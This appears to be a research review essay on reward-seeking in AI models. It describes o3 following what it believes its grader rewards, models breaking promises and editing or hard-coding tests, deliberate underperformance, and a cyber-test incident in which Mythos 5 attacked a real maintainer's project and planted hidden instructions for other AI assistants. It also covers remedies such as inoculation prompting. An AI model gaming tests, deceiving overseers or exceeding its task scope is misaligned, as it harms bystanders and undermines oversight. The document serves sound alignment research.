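The pairs without the grader serve as controls. If training had only made o3 better at absorbing documents, or more eager to please any authority, the gaps between users, leadership and EU law should have widened too, but they stayed fairly flat. This rules out a general change of that kind, but not one specific to documents about graders. For instance, as o3 became a better programmer, it might have come to associate coding with graders more than with company leaders. The rise across the ten tasks with dilemmas is somewhat at odds with this explanation. Setting the grader against Python's official style guide would test it more directly,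 but the researchers have not done so.

The researchers checked whether the late checkpoint simply found the grader documents more believable than the others. It rated all the documents slightly less realistic than the early checkpoint had, and the drop was similar for each authority. They consider this weak evidence, because a model's rating of a document in its prompt may not reflect how thoroughly it learned the document in training.

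A stronger alternative explanation is that the late checkpoint recalled the documents more often as it worked. To test this, the researchers looked only at answers whose reasoning correctly recalled someone's preference. The average gap still grew, with at least 99.7% probability for each pairing with the grader. However, the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten added tasks, and none on some of them.

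The models also recalled some parties' preferences more readily than others'. While coding, the checkpoints almost never brought up what users, leadership or the law preferred, although they could usually answer direct questions about it. So a model can side with the grader without first considering and rejecting what the user wants. Similarly, after the leadership-loyal model learned that EU law and leadership favored different styles, it correctly named the one the law favored only 27% of the time. When the researchers trained it on the same EU documents alone, it was right every time. Its loyalty seems to have affected both which facts it used and how it used them.

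The probabilities in the table account for chance in a model's answers but not in its finetuning. The evaluations for a given pairing all use the same six finetuned copies of each checkpoint, so an unusual copy would affect all 14 evaluations. Højmark and colleagues repeated one setting five times with a smaller model and an earlier version of the method, and the rates stayed within 6 points of one another. That spread is small compared with typical gaps of 30 to 60 points, although the repeated runs shared more than 80% of their documents.

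### When honesty depends on the grader

A model might follow the grader's preference on quotation marks because the choice is unimportant, but still follow its developer on serious matters. The researchers therefore ran a version where the model had to choose between honesty and finishing a task.

In their test, the model needs a particular file-editing tool to complete some code. It can get permission to use the tool only by promising a supervisor that it never will, so it has to break the promise or leave the task unfinished. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates, each based on about 300 runs:

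| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint went against what it believed leadership wanted in both conditions. It usually broke its promise when it believed leadership wanted honesty, and usually kept it when it believed leadership wanted the task done. The 9% rate of broken promises is no more reassuring than the 87% rate, because in both cases the model did what it believed the grader rewarded.

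The rates need careful interpretation because the document training itself affected honesty. At the early checkpoint, both copies broke the promise much less often than the model had before it read any documents. The 87% rate at the late checkpoint was close to the original rate. So the model already broke the promise most of the time before the document training, and learning that the grader rewards honesty largely stopped it from doing so.

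The researchers suspect that training on so many documents about promises made the models generally more honest, whichever side the documents said the grader took. Neither rate is therefore a good estimate of how often an unmodified checkpoint would break a promise. The difference between the two rates is more reliable, since both copies were trained on documents about honesty and promises.

In a second task, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies figures in a report to a regulator. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one. Højmark and colleagues conclude that a strongly reward-seeking model might be honest only because it infers that someone is grading honesty, and might stop being honest if the grading changed or ended. The experiment supports the claim about a change in grading, but it didn't remove the grader, so what the model would do without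 one remains a prediction.

### Models trained to hack their tests

Models that learned to cheat on tests provide another check, because many of them should be more sensitive than usual to what the grader rewards. Redwood Research trained two such models, one from gpt-oss-120b and one from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It trained both on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues had no part in the training, so they couldn't have tuned the models to suit the method.

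The researchers measured how much each model favoured the grader's preference between comprehensions and loops, averaged over the three opposing authorities. After training in reward hacking, this measure rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Against users alone, it rose from 29 to 83 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 0 to 7 for Kimi K2.5.

The smaller effect in Kimi fits Redwood Research's impression that Kimi had absorbed the training less strongly and was slower to start seeking reward. But the documents were also less suitable for Kimi, because they described OpenAI's graders and leadership, and what OpenAI's leadership wants has little relevance to a model from another company. Comparing Kimi before and after its training avoids some of this problem, but Kimi may never have connected the fictional OpenAI grader with its own. Kimi's results on the promise-breaking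 task were also mixed, partly because it almost never wrote code that catches errors there, whatever the documents said. A rate so close to zero makes its log-odds gap very uncertain.

Both models responded more to the grader's preferences than the originals did, even though the documents never mentioned the tricks these models had practised. A model that had learned only to edit test files would have no reason to change its quotation marks when the grader's preference changed. The result is therefore good evidence that the gpt-oss model had learned something broader than a trick, and weaker evidence that Kimi had.

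The document training also changed these models' behavior. Afterwards, the gpt-oss hacker edited its test file in only 2% of runs, no more than the ordinary model did. It still passed a deliberately impossible test in 39% of runs, against 16% for the ordinary model, mainly by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected for that one input. Some of its cheating had survived, so the researchers were still measuring a reward hacker, though it behaved somewhat differently from the one Redwood Research had trained.

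### How far the results reach

The trend comes from one training run of one model. OpenAI never released these checkpoints, and they lacked the safety training that public models normally get, so the results don't establish how strongly the released o3, or any later model, follows its grader. Training changes meant to make models follow intent may reduce reward-seeking, or may only train a model to act as if a different grader will score it. The results do show that reward-seeking can grow during training for capability alone, which is a reason to measure it before safety training makes it harder to see.

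Most of the tasks were short and simple. The results might differ on work that lasts days, and the researchers found that a model is less likely to recall its new beliefs in more complicated settings. They also had to revise the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably, so finding no gap in a new model could mean either that the model is free of reward-seeking or that the method needs more adjustment.

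The comparison covers only the authorities the researchers chose. Some other source of guidance, such as OpenAI's written specification of how its models should behave, might outweigh the grader. The method also assumes that the model connects the fictional grader with whatever it thinks is scoring its work. Højmark and colleagues expect more capable models to make this connection more easily, because they should have clearer concepts of their users, developers and graders. But they acknowledge that heavy reinforcement learning could reshape those concepts so that ordinary documents describe them badly.

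A more capable model might also notice that some of its beliefs are implausible and were probably planted, and then hide its real preferences. The documents were supposed to avoid this suspicion. The researchers used language models to search about 80,000 transcripts for such doubts and read the most suspicious ones themselves. They found one case, in which a reward hacker wondered whether its information about the grader was a "red herring". The search could find only doubts that a model wrote down, so it is weak evidence about models that can keep such thoughts out of their written reasoning.

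Finally, the gap doesn't show why a model cares what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker and a schemer would both adopt the grader's preferred quotation marks, and both would break the promise if they believed the grader rewarded doing so. To tell them apart, researchers would need a situation where pleasing the grader no longer helped the schemer reach its goal, and none of these experiments creates one.

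## Whether models pursue reward or repeat trained habits

Højmark and colleagues worked out what influenced o3 by changing its beliefs and comparing its choices. Reasoning models also write out their thoughts before they answer, so if training made o3 pay more attention to graders, some of that attention should appear there.

### What o3 wrote about its graders

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines a stretch of o3's training that aimed only to make the model more capable and came before any safety training. An automated monitor flagged passages in o3's reasoning about how someone might score or supervise the model, where the scenario itself did not raise the subject. The researchers call this *metagaming*, a term from tabletop games for choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game. In one example, o3 faced a programming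 task that has no solution. It considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its code, and whether they would detect its workaround for the requirements.

Although the training included no alignment tests, the share of alignment evaluations in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on capability evaluations, but broader reasoning about scores and supervision increased on both kinds of evaluation, so the model was not just getting better at spotting staged moral dilemmas. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report similar increases in more recent training runs.

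On a task about falsifying logs, a growing share of o3's answers mentioned graders or monitors during training. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because o3 wrote about as much at the end of training as at the start. The incentives in the task mattered more. In one evaluation, the prompt said that scoring above a threshold would block the model's release, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. The model talked more about being evaluated as training went on in this version, but not in a version where scoring below the threshold would block release.

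Such passages are hard to count because a search for the word "grader" would have missed many of them. Late in training, o3 often used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it, and the researchers found these only by reading many transcripts. It also used "Redwood", the name of a research organisation, for almost anything to do with AI safety.

Misconduct did not always increase as o3 thought more about graders. On a task where the model could lie to a safety board about its own survey answers, the rate of misconduct fluctuated and ended near where it began. In many other evaluations, the rate rose or stayed high. Other experiments have found that a model trained on narrow misconduct can take on a generally villainous character. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no such persona in o3, and no misaligned answers on two sets of questions designed to reveal one.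 Successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training tasks, so o3 probably didn't learn to think about graders mainly by cheating successfully.

Safety training had mixed effects. Between the end of capability training and the release of o3, reasoning about graders on the impossible programming task fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On the task where a high score could block release, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On the log task, reasoning about graders fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest on the log task for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about graders.

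The reasoning was rare in everyday use. After checking flagged cases by hand, the researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The samples are recent, probably from models newer than o3, and the rates include only thoughts that a model wrote down and a monitor caught. Even if the true rates were a hundred times higher, models would do most real work without writing down a thought about a grader.

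### A plain instruction and a hint about the score

In realistic scenarios, it is unclear what the model thinks is going on. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a companion essay, removes the scenario, so there is no story for the model to recognise as real or fake. The prompt gives the model a simple instruction and a hint that a different answer will score better, and the researchers count how often the model follows the hint.

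The version from late in o3's capability training followed the hint more often than both the early version and the released one, no matter how the researchers worded the instruction. It ignored the hint when the label was something to avoid, such as "cost" or "loss", and increasingly followed it when the label was "score" or "grade", so it was not just reacting to a conspicuous detail. It also followed a hint written in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language, after decoding it by reasoning alone.

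The researchers then told the model that using the hint would be misaligned, and told it more and more emphatically that they did not want it to. The late version still sometimes used the hint. It also used the hint when the prompt said that an audit was almost certain, or that a human would read its reasoning after any violation. In some of these cases, it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

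An assistant that cheats only because it thinks users want whatever earns reward should stop after such clear statements, so the results count against that innocent explanation. They don't rule it out, because the model may not have believed the statements. The researchers warn against assuming that a model will act as if a claim is true just because the prompt states it. The environment measures which reading of a contradictory prompt the model leans towards, and during capability training it leaned further towards the score.

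The released o3 followed the hint less often. In the discussion below the essay, one of the researchers says that safety training definitely did not remove the tendency completely, and that the biggest open question is how much it removed and how much it only masked. The same researcher would bet that the released model often avoids the hint because it suspects an alignment test, a possibility that comes up at length in its reasoning. Nobody has yet tested whether that suspicion causes the better behaviour in this environment.

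### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

Both studies suggest that o3 was trying to work out what would score well. A 2026 essay on LessWrong argues that this describes models in only some of the situations where people use them. It distinguishes two behaviours that reward can produce: *reflexes*, which are trained habits that stay the same whatever the model learns about its situation, and *flexible pursuit*, in which the model changes its methods when the evidence about what earns reward changes. Alex Meinke similarly distinguishes taking actions that lead to high reward from thinking about the grading process in order to optimise for it.

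The essay's main example of a reflex is the style of Anthropic's model Fable 5. Like other current models, Fable has verbal mannerisms that many users dislike, and a common guess is that another language model gave these mannerisms high scores when judging it in training. If a user explains why a mannerism doesn't work, Fable can agree and even give a better explanation, but it keeps using the mannerism. A model that aimed to please the user would stop, and so would one that aimed to convince a judge that the user was pleased, since any competent judge could see the complaint.

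According to the essay, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the report that accompanied their release, found that directly changing the model's internal activity made some of the mannerisms less common, which prompting rarely does. The essay suggests that the change may have made the model care less about what a judge would want, or that the model may simply have avoided a style it associates with AI systems that pander to judges. If the first explanation is right, some habits that look completely mechanical come partly from sensitivity to a judge.

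The essay accepts that models pursue scores flexibly and ruthlessly in graded episodes, its term for tasks that look like training exercises or benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated so much in METR's tests that METR could not give it a meaningful score. Its author used the same model almost every day for software work and never saw it do anything that clearly counted as cheating. A model that treated every request as graded would waste much of its time looking for answer keys that don't exist. The essay concludes that models can tell graded episodes from ordinary use, and that the influence reward still has in ordinary use is mostly reflex.

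Suppose a coding assistant has learned to pass median tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The views differ on what it will do when the scoring changes:

| Change | Flexible pursuit everywhere | Reflex | Pursuit only where the task looks graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader now fails hard-coded answers | Stops hard-coding | Goes on hard-coding | Stops in an exercise with a score |
| The old trick no longer works | Looks for another | Repeats it | Looks for another in an exercise, but rarely in ordinary work |
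| The same request comes without any sign of a grader | Still tries to guess what a grader would want | Does whatever it practised on similar code | Tries to write what the user needs |

The contrastive results favour flexible pursuit of reward in short coding tasks, since o3 changed its style to match what it believed its grader wanted, and a trained habit would not have changed with that belief. The essay describes these results as convincing. They don't distinguish between the first and last columns, because the tasks were the kind of short, checkable exercise that a model might associate with grading.

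One of the researchers behind those results replied that the essay relied too heavily on its author's personal experience, and that other users see models hack tests in everyday coding fairly often. Another reader described asking an agent to keep working until a few hundred tests passed. Hours later the agent reported success, but it had disabled 15 of the tests and hard-coded the answers to 10 others. This could fit the essay's view, because an instruction to loop until every test passes closely resembles a graded episode. But the agent was also working alone for hours, and the same reader suggested that long unsupervised work may matter more than the presence of a score, although the two usually occur together in ordinary use.

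An informal experiment in the essay comes closer to separating the two explanations. When the author gave a model a numerical score to improve, it found solutions that raised the score but didn't do what the author wanted. The author then removed the score and put the judge's criteria in the prompt as a guide to what was wanted. The new solutions were perhaps slightly worse by the original score but much better by the author's own standards. The author did not study this systematically, and because the criteria were added when the score was removed, seeing the criteria may have helped as much as losing the score.

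Good conduct in ordinary work is also weaker evidence against reward-seeking than the essay makes it seem. Another commenter points out that companies probably train models on realistic requests too, and grade the responses against long lists of criteria. A model can't easily guess or exploit those criteria, so its best way to score well may be to do what a reasonable user would want. If so, a reward-seeker would also give sensible advice about software design, for the same reason it would write a correct median function when the tests are sound.

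The essay also objects to the concept of metagaming. A prompt rarely states where its scenario ends. Two people may write the same prompt when one doesn't want the model to think about grading at all and the other wants it to consider exactly what a good answer must satisfy. To tell which is meant, the model has to think about the person who wrote the task, so some of what the monitor flagged could be an attempt to infer intent. The essay's best example is a badly worded question about whether a text was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior", where o3 tried to recall the dataset that the question came from. The researcher replied that this transcript was included to show how tangled the reasoning can become, agreed that the concept was loose, and noted that the study does not call metagaming harmful in itself. The objection is weaker for the toy environment, where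 the prompt stated explicitly that the researchers did not want the model to use the hint.

The two sides ended the exchange closer than its tone suggests. Both accept that models sometimes adapt to what they think a grader wants, that o3 showed no villainous character, and that the behaviour depends on context. The researcher agreed it was reasonable to claim that reward-seeking may be more reflexive in some contexts than in others, and less common in real use. They still disagree about how often ordinary work triggers reward-seeking. There may be no sharp boundary between a trained reflex and the pursuit of reward. One reader argued that more varied training could gradually make a reflex sensitive to more features of the situation, until it worked much like pursuit.

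### Why the aim behind the reward is hard to identify

Even if o3 was pursuing its score flexibly in the toy environment, the score could have been an end in itself or a means to a later goal. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that metagaming may be hard to classify definitively as either. When colleagues suggested that the late version of o3 was just a reward-seeker, and so less worrying than a schemer, one of the researchers answered, "we can't tell what it is".

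The usual way to find out would be an honest test, in which developers credibly offer the model reward for bad conduct. But late in its capability training, o3 responded to almost any mention of reward with pages of speculation about what the task was really for, including what the task's designers might want it to think they wanted. This speculation could lead it to almost any answer, for almost any reason. If a model doesn't take an offer at face value, its response can't show what it would do if the offer were real. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests either reading the model's internal computations to find what its good behaviour depends on, or changing its beliefs and observing what it then does. The contrastive method changes beliefs, but so far only about what the grader prefers.

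A commenter replied that the toy environment is already an honest test, and that the way o3 failed it is evidence of what the model pursues. A schemer would avoid such an obvious hack, because it would show developers that something is wrong, and they could easily train the behaviour out. A model that seeks influence after release, one of the fitness-seekers that Redwood Research describes, would avoid the hack for the same reason. On this view, a model that uses the hack probably pursues little beyond the current score.

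The researcher gave several reasons to doubt this. Training had not yet put much pressure on the model to look well-behaved, so it had no reason to think an obvious hack would have bad consequences for it. Developers seldom delay a release or heavily retrain a model because it cheated on a small exercise, and a schemer could know that. The model also often expected to get away with the hack or decided that the developers wanted it, and in those cases it wasn't knowingly revealing its scheming. Finally, a model that first sought reward to gain power might come to seek reward as a rule of thumb, without thinking about power each time.

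The commenter maintained that the hack would still be a very bad idea for a coherent schemer, and expected developers to get better at removing the cause of such behaviour rather than its symptoms. That is reasonable if being exposed would seriously set back the schemer's goals. An honest test can separate a schemer from a reward-seeker only when accepting the offer would make the schemer give up something it cares about, and it gives up almost nothing in a toy puzzle that rarely leads to retraining. Taking the hint is therefore some evidence for simple reward-seeking, but not enough to approve a model for higher-stakes work. The researcher doesn't think this version of o3 was secretly pursuing a long-term plan, because it was too weak to carry one out coherently. That argument depends on o3's limited abilities, and later models can work on tasks for much longer.

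### Judging an attack harmful and attacking anyway

Mythos 5's attack during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 raises the question of motive outside a toy setting. AISI had given the model a capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise in breaking into a simulated network to retrieve hidden data, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model caused no real-world harm.

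Järviniemi and colleagues tested what the model would have done with better information by returning it to the moment before it submitted the code. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. They removed misleading words such as "persona" from this summary and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. From each edited summary, they let one copy of the model continue for up to 50 turns with a simulated internet, and asked another copy direct questions. They counted both preparing and attempting an attack.

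After about four added statements about the maintainer, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16 statements, it carried on with the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it carried on in 3 of 25 runs. An assistant that cared about what its overseers wanted should not have needed the prohibition, since it had already judged the attack to be outside its task.

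Other models showed the same gap. Six of the seven in the main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said this would harm real people. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three Claude models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) and slight or absent in the rest. Opus 5.5 was the exception in both comparisons. It never attacked, though its reasoning showed more suspicion that it might be in an alignment test.

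The models may not have had these answers in mind while they worked. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the runs with all 16 statements, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the runs went on, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found nothing to support this.

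The reasons it gave were poor. It often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, found in the project, as proof that the maintainer was a staged target, though many real programmers keep such files. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the only route it had found must be the intended one. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such invalid arguments, all supporting the conclusion that would let the model continue. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. However, they had no access to the training and describe their evidence as fairly indirect.

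This complicates the distinction between knowing what people want and acting on it. Mythos 5 could judge the attack correctly when asked, but the demands of the task seem to have influenced its conclusions while it worked. Anthropic also found that one of its own monitors would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound acceptable.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 new simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and each of the others in 8% or fewer. When Mythos 5 stopped short, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an email account. Opus 5 mostly wrote that the attack was out of scope or harmful. The later Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment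 test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because it stated in 89% of its runs that its results were fabricated.

A fixed reflex is a poor explanation for Mythos 5's persistence. When it met an obstacle on one route, it looked for another, which fits the LessWrong essay's account of flexible pursuit in a task that looks graded. But it may not have been pursuing reward. Järviniemi and colleagues think its most likely motive was to complete the assigned task, and in a capture-the-flag exercise, a model trying to finish the task and a model trying to get a high score would both look for the flag. The replays changed what the model knew about the maintainer but not what it believed about the scoring. A contrastive version could lead one copy of the model to believe that graders fail any run that affects someone outside the exercise,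 and another to believe that they check only for the flag. If both copies attacked equally often, reward-seeking would be a poor explanation, and a drive to finish the task or a trained habit of persistence would be more likely.

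## Training changes meant to make intent-following last

Training may have strengthened the tendency by rewarding results that Mythos 5 reached in ways nobody wanted, whether it was aiming for reward or only for the flag. The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding results reached in those ways.

### Making the reward agree with intent

Suppose again that one coding task in fifty has a faulty test. An intent-following assistant gets a reward of 0 on that task and 1 on the other 49, so it averages 0.98. A reward-seeker that anticipates the faulty tests averages 1. If the developers repair half of the faulty tests, the intent-follower's average rises to 0.99, and if they repair all of them, both assistants average 1.

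However, repairing the tests can't make the reward-seeker score lower than the intent-follower. As long as the reward-seeker predicts the repaired tests correctly, it does whatever they reward and still averages a score of 1. Better graders therefore remove the pressure against intent-following, but the reward-seeker keeps its aim and only learns something new about what the grader rewards.

The timing of the repairs may matter. In the mixture model that Barzdukas and colleagues analysed, when two policies both earn the highest reward, the one with more weight increases its lead. If real training works like that, early repairs would help intent-following stay dominant, but the same repairs would help reward-seeking if made after it had taken over.

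Redwood Research recommends better reward signals, especially late in training and in fields such as safety research, where bad work is hard to spot, though it doesn't expect them to align the model. A reward-seeking model might need only a few examples to work out what a new grader rewards, and none if it trusts its developers' description of the grader. Developers could then steer it towards good work on anything they can plausibly measure. The descriptions would have to be honest, because a model that keeps learning from its interactions will probably notice when they aren't.

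Graders that look at more than the code could in principle tell the two assistants apart. Redwood Research suggests basing part of the reward on how the model reached its decision, using its written reasoning or its internal computations. A reward-seeker that writes a correct median function could then lose reward for how it decided to write it. But training against this evidence could make the evidence useless, since the model may only learn to reason in a way that looks better.

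### Making the instructions agree with the reward

Developers are unlikely to find every faulty test, but they can also leave the reward unchanged and change the request, which is called *inoculation prompting*. In the median example, the training prompt would add that passing the tests is the only goal and that any way of passing them is fine. An assistant that returns 2 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 is then following its instructions, so the intent-follower and the reward-seeker both average a reward of 1 even with the faulty tests in place. The developers remove the extra text when they release the model. They hope that a model that never had to disobey to earn reward will also obey ordinary requests, which don't permit hacks.

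The case for inoculation prompts, which give a model permission to cheat during training, rests largely on work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025. They used reinforcement learning on coding tasks that models could cheat on. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. This is called *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate cheating with misalignment in pretraining, and that permission to cheat interrupts this association. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), using inoculation prompts in training reduced the other misconduct by 75–90% in tests without those prompts.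 Anthropic has since begun to use the method on the Claude models it releases.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both effects with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, on 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect. The prompt described possible hacks, such as ending the program before any test could run. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time. Jose and Stastny then tested for misconduct outside the programming problems. In one scenario, the model could blackmail someone to stop a company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. In another, a trading assistant could frame a human colleague to gain more influence. Misconduct rose as models learned to hack, but models that learned under a prompt calling hacking acceptable scored about as well as models that never hacked.

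The UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation when it ran a replication with other models. The wording of the prompts may be part of the reason, since Jose found in earlier work that complex traits need specific prompts. Giving a model permission to hack can also make it learn to hack sooner during training.

Inoculation prompting requires control over the training prompts, which developers lose if a customer trains the model further. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to inoculate the model beforehand by finetuning it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed to adopt this view. It spoke well of reward hacking, kept that position in debates, and approved of its own hacked answers more than the original model did. But after it learned to hack, its misconduct scores were higher than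 those of a model that had never seen the documents, ranging from 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents.

The same technique worked for creating a link the model didn't already have. After training on documents in which reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to hack also gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that this amount of training on documents can add an association but not override a strong existing one. They tested only one model on one set of tasks, and much more training on documents might work better. Still, the model's stated approval of hacking didn't predict how later training would change it.

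Inoculation can't turn a reward-seeker into an intent-follower. A reward-seeker passes the tests with or without the permissive prompts, so training has nothing to penalise. Inoculation instead helps a model that already follows intent, because the model no longer loses reward for doing so. Redwood Research thinks the method is promising and suggests adding a smaller amount of reinforcement learning without the permissive prompts, on tasks where the developers trust the grading. Without this addition, developers depend entirely on how the model behaves once the prompts are removed.

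Redwood Research also worries that inoculation could prevent reward-seeking but produce schemers instead. A capable model may understand that the prompts are meant to preserve its instruction-following during training. A schemer preserves its own goal in much the same way, so inoculation might make that strategy easier to discover.

In a related proposal, Redwood Research accepts that flawed rewards will produce some reward-seeking and tries to choose a harmless form of it. Developers would give the model a *spillway motivation*, a desire for a high score that is easy to satisfy. When people use the model, the developers would assign it a high score, leaving its other motives to guide the work. If those include following intent, the user benefits. But this approach could also make reward hacking more common, and it could tie the model's skills to the desire for a score, so that the model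 works less well once that desire is satisfied.

### Misconduct that comes back in the right context

After inoculation, a model can behave well in ordinary tests and still misbehave when the input resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on a set of ordinary answers plus 90 that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. When questions used the format of those 90 examples, the resulting models said their name was Hitler 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with an inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the new models almost never claimed to be Hitler without the prompt, but nearly always did with it.

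Other prompts had the same effect less reliably. Telling a model to be funny when role-playing made the Hitler persona return in up to 90% of answers from some training runs and in none from others. Even an instruction *never* to adopt an unexpected character made it return at substantial rates. With a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases of it had this effect. If something similar happens with reward hacking, a user who tells the assistant not to hard-code answers might cause it to hard-code them, because the request resembles the training prompt that permitted hard-coding.

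These experiments trained models to imitate given answers. Anthropic's reinforcement learning differs in two ways that seem to help. First, the model learns from its own attempts. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers, the original inoculation prompt led to misaligned answers on unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the false answers itself and 21.6% if another model had. Second, Anthropic's models reasoned before answering. Adding written reasoning to the training examples reduced the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. Neither change eliminated misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how much misconduct such triggers still cause in released models.

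Developers who use inoculation know which prompt they used, so they can start from it when looking for other prompts that might bring back the suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the internal activity that different prompts produce just before a model answers. The closer this activity is to what the inoculation prompt produces, the more of the suppressed behaviour returns. Similarity of internal activity predicts this better than similarity of wording.

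### Training on written principles

Developers can also tell the model what they want and train it to reason from that. OpenAI calls its version *deliberative alignment*. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research used it on covert actions, such as lying to a user or deliberately leaving out important information. One of the researchers describes the study in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* The training went as follows:

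1. The researchers wrote up to a page of principles, beginning with a ban on covert actions and strategic deception.
2. They put these in the prompts of o3 and o4-mini, gave the models tasks, and kept the attempts in which a model behaved honestly and reasoned from the principles.
3. They trained the models to imitate those attempts with the principles removed from the prompt.
4. They continued with reinforcement learning on similar tasks, rewarding what the models did and ignoring their reasoning.

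In the training tasks, the model could not produce the requested result without breaking a rule, and it earned reward for reporting the problem instead of secretly breaking the rule. To keep the model from learning to refuse everything, the researchers added nearly identical tasks that it could complete honestly.

They then tested the models in 26 environments, which included opportunities for sabotage, reward hacking and deliberate underperformance. Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. These counts are cautious because people read the reasoning behind every suspected case and included it only if the model clearly meant to deceive. Looser criteria would about double the figures. In the remaining cases, a model sometimes ignored the principles, sometimes cited them and lied anyway, and very occasionally invented a principle that required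 it to lie.

A model could have improved on the tests by becoming honest or by learning to recognise tests of honesty. After training, both models wrote more often that someone was testing their alignment, in about 5% of cases. To find out whether these statements affected behaviour, the researchers removed them from a model's reasoning, which raised the rate of covert actions from 13% to 24%. Inserting them elsewhere lowered the rate from 24% to 18%. Some of the good behaviour therefore depended on the models' reasoning that they were being tested, though the speaker thinks this is very unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

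Højmark and colleagues also note that the study's training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. They regard this as preliminary support for the idea that training can change a model's beliefs about what earns reward in particular settings without changing its goals. A reward-seeking model might learn that graders penalise covert actions in tasks with an explicit rule and have no reason to avoid such actions where it expects a different grader, whereas a model that had come to value honesty would avoid them more widely.

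The best evidence for a deeper change comes from a test in which the researchers first trained o4-mini to sabotage GPT-5 covertly. After the training on principles, o4-mini attempted sabotage much less often. When it did, it often acted openly, and in some runs it announced the sabotage beforehand and emailed people about it afterwards. The training had weakened the aim of sabotaging GPT-5 as well as the habit of concealing it. But the researchers could still find situations in which the model sabotaged GPT-5 covertly. They had also trained the aim into the model themselves shortly before, and an aim that had developed over a long course of reinforcement learning might be harder to remove.

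### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

In the OpenAI study, the models learned from examples of good behaviour that came with reasons. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, examined how much the reasons contribute. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant discussing its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

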